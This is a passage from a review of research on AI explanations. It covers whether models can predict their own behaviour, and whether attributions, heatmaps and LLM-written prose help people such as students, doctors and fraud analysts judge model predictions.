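| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The table supports this, but it also shows that explanations from a model with no information about the one it is explaining provide about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit probably comes from criteria that all these models share, such as treating age as a risk factor for heart disease. Shared criteria don't help explain a model's use of an unusual criterion, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

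Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict its own behaviour and, separately, the other's. A model with private access to its own workings should have an advantage in predicting itself, but neither model did. The two studies differ in models, tasks and the use of training, so the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured could still be real.

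Training does improve prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on yes-or-no questions about their own past responses, such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed the answer. Both models became much better at answering questions about new conversations and about planted hints absent from their training. Some of the hints agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway, so always blaming the hint would not have worked. Earlier training methods had generalised poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite one by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on a wider range of questions.

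The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. This again suggests that they had learned to judge what influences a model's answers in general, rather than to observe themselves.

Training the same models to write free-text explanations gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had decided its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong.

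Free-text rationales and attributions can be compared by giving one predictor a rationale and another an attribution of the same answer, then testing how well each predicts the model's behaviour. This comparison may be unfair because many attribution methods work by changing the input. An attribution by occlusion, for example, may already contain the result of the edit that the predictor has to judge. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such methods for this reason. They tested three tools that only read the activity inside a network, and none of them improved a predictor's accuracy over reading the conversation alone.

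## Which explanations help people judge a prediction?

People who read an explanation may like it, understand the model better, or make better decisions, and one of these can happen without the others. Researchers measure liking with ratings, understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, and decisions by comparing people's final answers with the correct ones.

### Predicting the model's output

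In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's outputs. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one test, students predicted a network's outputs without explanations, then studied explanations and predicted the same outputs again. These explanations covered different inputs from those in the questions, because a LIME explanation reveals the output for its own input. In the other test, students predicted the network's output for an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original. The network was wrong on half the inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs just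 by knowing the right labels.

Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. Explanations that showed a similar training example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from 63 per cent. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about one look significant. But the margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the other explanations may have helped a little.

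In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative after an edit replaced three words. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so a student who trusted it had no reason to expect the change.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were not a useful guide to the students' understanding.

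### What the reader has to know

Someone who understands a model may still not notice when it is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate the right answer f(x), the model's answer g(x) and the model's error:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods compute an explanation from the model, g, alone. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help a reader predict the model's output. But if she already sees the model's answer and knows nothing about the task, the explanation can't help her find the right answer or detect an error. The proof assumes that the model's answer is its best possible guess, so the explanation contains no further information about the right answer, f.

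Their example is an alien that sorts news articles by topic but can't read any human language. If an attribution highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the label "sports", but not whether the connection is correct. Its best policy is therefore to accept every prediction.

A person can compare the explanation with what she knows. She may know that a feature is irrelevant, or that it should push the prediction the other way. A loan officer who sees that a rejection was based on the applicant's postcode has a reason to doubt it. Her knowledge can also mislead her. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago", which was a useful clue because people who invent a review of a Chicago hotel tend to name the city instead of a street or neighbourhood. A reader who didn't know this might dismiss the word as irrelevant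 and wrongly doubt the prediction.

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and a highlight on one of the two features. For 106 of them, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", so these participants couldn't use what they knew about age and education. This group agreed with the prediction 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the others.

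The highlight had a small effect. Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When a prediction fitted those beliefs, they agreed with it in 91 per cent of responses if the highlight was on education and 84 per cent if it was on age. When a prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed in between 22 and 25 per cent of responses, wherever the highlight was. The researchers invented the predictions, so the experiment measures agreement rather than the quality of decisions.

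### Chest X-rays with maps and text

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who knew the task because they had trained in reading chest X-rays, though they weren't specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70 per cent of the time. It came alone for 20 of the X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports, so they sounded like a radiologist whether or not they were faithful.

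When participants ranked the four versions, text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text with maps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and maps alone (3.11). They judged the version with maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

Across all the X-rays, participants' diagnoses were about equally accurate with every version. When the AI's advice was wrong, however, participants who saw only text were right 7.3 percentage points less often than those who saw text and maps, and 6.2 points less often than those who saw only maps. This is over-reliance, or accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time with text alone, and 63.8 per cent on average with the other versions.

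A greater readiness to agree also has benefits, since most of the advice was right. Suppose text costs 7 points of accuracy on wrong advice and adds 3 points on right advice. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, the two effects cancel:

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, the same text would raise accuracy by 2 points. A hospital might still reject that trade-off if it employs the doctor mainly to catch the AI's mistakes.

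The effect also depended on how factually correct the explanation was. Three radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation, and Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. An explanation of wrong advice can still be fairly correct in this sense if it points to real signs in the X-ray that would matter for the suggested finding.

| Advice | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
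|---|---|---|
| right | supports the right answer | casts doubt on the right answer |
| wrong | supports the wrong answer | helps to expose the mistake |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. In those cases, participants' accuracy with text and maps together was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with maps alone. When the quality did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 with text and maps together, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

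With text alone, the correctness of the explanation made less difference. When fairly correct text accompanied wrong advice, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. When poor text accompanied right advice, they mostly followed the advice and were right 6.6 points more often than with poor maps. Poor maps made participants warier of the advice than poor text did. When participants rightly rejected the advice, they found maps more useful the less correct the maps were.

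Extra reading time probably doesn't explain the advantage of the combination, because participants took 43 seconds per X-ray with text and maps and almost exactly as long with text alone. Some of the differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, but the benefit of the combination in matching cases still was. The researchers chose X-rays with a wide spread of explanation quality. In a hospital whose explanations were usually good, both right advice and the rare wrong advice would more often come with good explanations.

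### Highlights people like

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared explanations from people and machines. They gave 136 people eight short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI, and asked whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some groups saw highlights from Integrated Gradients, from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, or from people who had answered the same questions. Other groups read explanations by people or by ChatGPT. Others saw only the answer highlighted, only a supporting sentence from the passage, or no explanation.

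On a five-point scale, participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients, but not significantly more helpful than a highlight on the answer alone. Yet 72 per cent of decisions were correct with human highlights, compared with 81 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 79 per cent with no highlights. On a separate set of questions, 68 per cent were correct with ChatGPT's explanations and 73 per cent with none. None of these differences in accuracy was significant, and each group had only 15 or 16 people.

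Across all groups, participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers but also 48 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who found the explanations more helpful made somewhat worse decisions (a correlation of −0.26), and so did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues calculated these correlations over all the answers, but since nearly everyone accepted the right ones, most of the variation in scores must come from the wrong ones. The correlations don't show that helpful explanations caused the mistakes, because a participant who spots a wrong answer has good reason to call its explanation unhelpful.

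### Fraud analysts in a realistic setting

Testing explanations on professionals doing their own job is stricter. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three fraud analysts as they reviewed online payments with a model's risk score, with or without an attribution. The researchers credited the explanations with a significant rise in accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments, under conditions closer to the analysts' daily work, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

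In the new study, 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the company's real data, compared with half in the earlier study. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. Each version of the display covered 500 payments, up from 200 or 300. Two control versions highlighted random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

The new study also replaced accuracy with the share of revenue lost through mistakes:

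loss = (cost of blocked genuine sales + cost of approved frauds) / value of all genuine sales

Accuracy treats a $20 sale blocked by mistake and a $2,000 fraud approved by mistake as equally bad. The new measure weights each mistake by the value of the payment and includes other costs, such as lost customers.

| Information shown | Revenue lost (%) | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
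| payment data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 79 |
| data and risk score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 51 |
| with TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 67 |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 66 |
| with LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 58 |
| with random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 56 |
| with irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 62 |

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for such models. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved decisions. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time. The analysts also worked faster with the score alone than with any explanation.

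The researchers changed several conditions at once, so the comparison can't show which of them removed the earlier benefit. Measuring performance in money can't fully explain the missing benefit, since accuracy hardly rose either. Only three analysts took part, and they all saw the plain data first, then the score and then the explanations, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

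### Attribution scores rewritten as prose

Language models can now turn a list of SHAP scores into a paragraph. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for detecting money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts complained that charts of SHAP scores were slow to read and required them to know the definitions of the model's features. They preferred sentences such as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", and reported that these helped them form a first hypothesis faster. This is evidence that analysts like the sentences and perhaps work faster with them, but not that they make better decisions.

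*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found stories based on SHAP more convincing than the bare scores in 93 per cent of cases. With the stories, users also did much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning. But the stories had no visible effect on how often users agreed with the AI's decisions.

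In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested prose explanations on five tasks, but with language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments, with or without the explanations. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and usually the SHAP scores as well.

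The prose did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. When the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error, they were right 45.0 per cent of the time without prose, 47.9 per cent with it, and 45.8 per cent with prose about a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with it, and 3.90 with the mismatched prose. The rise with the mismatched prose fell just short of statistical significance, so it is at best suggestive evidence that any fluent text raises confidence.

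The clearest effect of the prose was harmful, as it led the judges to miss more unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues altered some of the inputs so that past consumption looked too low in winter and too high in summer, which made the forecasts unreliable. The judges identified 30 per cent of these cases without prose and only 15 per cent with it. The prose had described the strange inputs as if they made sense. People might do better or worse than these judges, and only an experiment with human readers could settle that. But the result suggests showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, as Lukassen and colleagues also recommend.

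### Written reasons or a plain probability

A system can also just report a confidence level. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared this with written explanations in experiments with university students. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

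In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who labelled news articles became more confident after seeing AI predictions and explanations, from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, but their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50 per cent. Participants saw the predictions and explanations together, so the rise in confidence can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

Cohen and colleagues then divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 25 per cent to between 54 and 61 per cent, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. The researchers also measured error recovery, the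 share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Error recovery was 16.2 per cent with written explanations and 37.5 per cent with probabilities, but the differences among the four groups that saw the AI's answer were not significant (p = .055). The written explanations also came from a different model than the probabilities, so the gap may partly reflect the models.

Written explanations did much better on verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Another 80 students, in four groups, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. As before, six of the model's ten answers were right.

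| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Error recovery (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| the AI's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Only the group with the AI's explanations beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent, and it also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but they have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits Chen and colleagues' theory, because people reading the verbal arguments could apply their own reasoning to them. But the two experiments also used different models, and the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the LSAT questions, so showing its probabilities was a weak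 alternative to showing explanations. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.
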